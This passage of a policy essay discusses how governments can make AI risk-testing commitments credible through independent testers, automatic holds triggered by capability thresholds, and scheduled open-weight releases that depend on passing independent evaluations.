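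This duty would give officials a reason not to run the test that triggers it. Independent testers can remedy that if they have access to the model, don't depend on developers for money and can publish findings without permission. The EU's scientific panel comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because its members can send a formal alert by majority vote. CAISI is in a weaker position because it is part of a department that promotes American business. Independent testers could also maintain the fixed baseline, since a government under pressure might reset it after each release.

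Standing powers deal most directly with time inconsistency. If crossing a threshold triggered an automatic hold with an expiry date, officials would not need the courage to impose one. Lobbyists would have to persuade them to lift the hold publicly, which is harder than privately persuading them to do nothing. The government would still not be completely bound, because the legislature could repeal the law that created these powers.

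Governments could also make it easier to keep a promise to act. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes letting American labs cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Businesses would then have other American models to use if the government blocked a release, and passing a test would become an ordinary condition of publication. The schedule would pressure evaluators to approve models that customers were expecting, so labs should not be allowed to choose their own evaluators.
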